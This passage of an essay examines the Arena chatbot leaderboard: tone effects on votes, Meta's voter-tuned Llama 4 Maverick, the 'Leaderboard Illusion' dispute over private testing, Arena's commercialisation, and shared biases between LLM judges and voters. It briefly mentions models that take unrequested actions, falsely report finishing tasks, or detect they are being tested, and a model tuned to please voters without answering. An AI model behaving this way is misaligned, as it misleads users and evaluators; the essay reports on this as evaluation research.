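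Voters also respond to tone. In *Sentiment Control*, Arena (the site's current name) added emojis and five levels of tone to the regression, and used a Google model to classify the chatbots' replies. Neutral replies lost to every tone except mildly negative. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked for insults. Controlling for tone and emojis raised Claude 3.7 in the ranking and lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

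### The Llama 4 version made for voters

That experimental version caused the site's first big scandal. In early April 2025, Maverick rose to second place, which puzzled people who had tried the public model and found it less impressive than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a different version, "optimized for conversationality", according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. In an example from Surge AI, someone asked this version what time it was, and it replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but didn't answer the question.

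The site's operators released more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the public version to the site. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, they wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized for human preference. They promised to tighten their rules.

The votes may have been a good measure of how much people liked the experimental model. But readers took the ranking as a guide to a model they could download, and more generally as a measure of ability. The episode was evidence that a developer could optimize a model directly for voters' taste.

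### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued from an analysis of two million battles involving 243 models that the site's rules gave large companies an unfair advantage. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

Singh and colleagues complained mainly about private testing. A developer could enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names, see their ratings, and publish only the best one. They counted 27 private models from Meta shortly before Llama 4's release, 10 from Google between January and March, and none from academic laboratories. Testing before release was common, and Arena (2025) counted more than 300 such evaluations by that April.

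A rating includes some luck, so the highest of several ratings is on average too high. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice and got ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. The operators, by then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. LMArena was right, but a developer who can keep the higher score and discard the lower one still benefits from that noise.

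The size of that benefit is disputed. The paper reports its simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ, which the researchers had chosen themselves. It estimated a gain of only 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes came in. Luck alone could plausibly produce a gain of that size. After 3,000 votes against equal opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest rating among 50 identical models would on average be a little over two standard errors too high.

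But developers don't normally test identical models. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, they were rated 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. LMArena replied that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This holds only if "best" means the model Arena voters like most. A developer that can test more versions is more likely to find one that suits these voters in particular, whether or not it is more accurate. Willison was disappointed that an earlier reply from the operators had skipped this point, and added that not publishing scores hides how well a developer is really doing.

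Singh and colleagues also found that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google's 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. Open-weight models have downloadable parameters but not necessarily public training data or code. LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of the battles, not 8.8%. These figures differ mostly because the lower one leaves out open-weight models. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models alone and 38.6% with open-weight models included. LMArena said the large companies' share was due to its showing the strongest models more often, to give visitors a better experience.

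The data is valuable because it shows developers what voters ask. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on different mixtures of examples, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70%. The win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the models improved little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much with voters. That is true, but Arena-Hard's developers promoted it for how closely it matched the Arena's ranking, and Chiang, one of the site's founders, had helped build it.

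LMArena revised its policy in May 2025. If a developer tests more than 10 versions in parallel, the released model's score is now "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while only 47 were officially listed as retired. In response, the operators promised a public list of retired models from June. They also promised to share all the votes behind the public ranking from July, so that anyone could recalculate it.

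The policy confirmed that every developer may test several versions privately. It didn't adopt the paper's two most important proposals, which were to publish every private score and to strictly limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three. A developer can still test many versions and release the one voters like most, but the extra votes reduce the role of luck.

### A company that ranks its customers

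The research project became a company in April 2025. LMArena promised to remain "a neutral, open, community-driven space" when it announced its first funding that May. It shortened its name to Arena in January 2026 and raised $150 million that month at a valuation of $1.7 billion, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In October it raised another $200 million at $3.1 billion.

Arena's income comes from evaluations it began selling to AI developers and other companies in September 2025. These use the voters' feedback to analyze a model's performance in detail. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put the service's annualized revenue at $100 million in June, up from $30 million in January.

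Arena sells its services to some of the companies it ranks. There is no evidence that a customer has bought a higher ranking, and publishing the votes would make crude manipulation easier to detect. Singh and colleagues described a subtler risk, which is that customers can use the detailed information they buy about what voters like to train models that do well in the public ranking.

The company has also moved beyond votes on chat answers. According to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), it now measures factual accuracy and the performance of agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as coding. In its October funding announcement, quoted in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), the company argued that fixed benchmarks fail once a model detects that it is being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves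 in real use.

A new alignment ranking compares models on whether they take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely report finishing a task. In the preliminary results, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth. A user who sees only the final report would have trouble telling whether the task was finished, so such a ranking needs more than votes between two answers.

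### When the judge and the voters share a taste

A judge whose ranking matches the Arena's can predict what Arena voters will like. But Gudibande and colleagues' warning about crowd workers applies here too. If the judge and the voters make the same mistake, their agreement won't reveal it.

Suppose 100 pairs each contain a correct answer and a wrong one, and the wrong answer looks more impressive in 30 of them. If the voters and judge A always choose the more impressive answer, they always agree, and both are wrong 30 times. Judge B always chooses the correct answer, so it agrees with the voters only 70% of the time. A researcher who selects the judge that agrees most often with the voters will choose A.

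The experts in Chiang and colleagues' study offer a glimpse of this in real data. These are GPT-4 Turbo's win rates according to each group:

| Opponent | Voters | GPT-4 as judge | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-13B | 81.2% | 78.8% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.3% | 79.4% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The voters and GPT-4 were within about three points of each other in both rows, and both gave the stronger model fewer wins than the people who had checked the facts did. With so few battles, some of that gap could be chance, but comparing GPT-4 only with the voters would have made it look almost exactly right.

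*Style Over Substance*, by Wu and Aji, tested crowd workers, experts and LLM judges on deliberately flawed answers and found that all three could be too lenient toward factual errors. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between LLM judges' preferences and more concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following.

Correcting both the judge and the votes for style removes some of the taste they share, but only for the features included in the correction. LMSYS's August 2024 correction covered length and formatting but not a cheerful tone. JudgeBench avoids relying on voters by checking the judge on questions with known answers. For open questions, the best available check is probably a smaller set of verdicts from people with the time and knowledge to look things up, although two such experts disagreed on up to a fifth of the battles in Chiang and colleagues' study.
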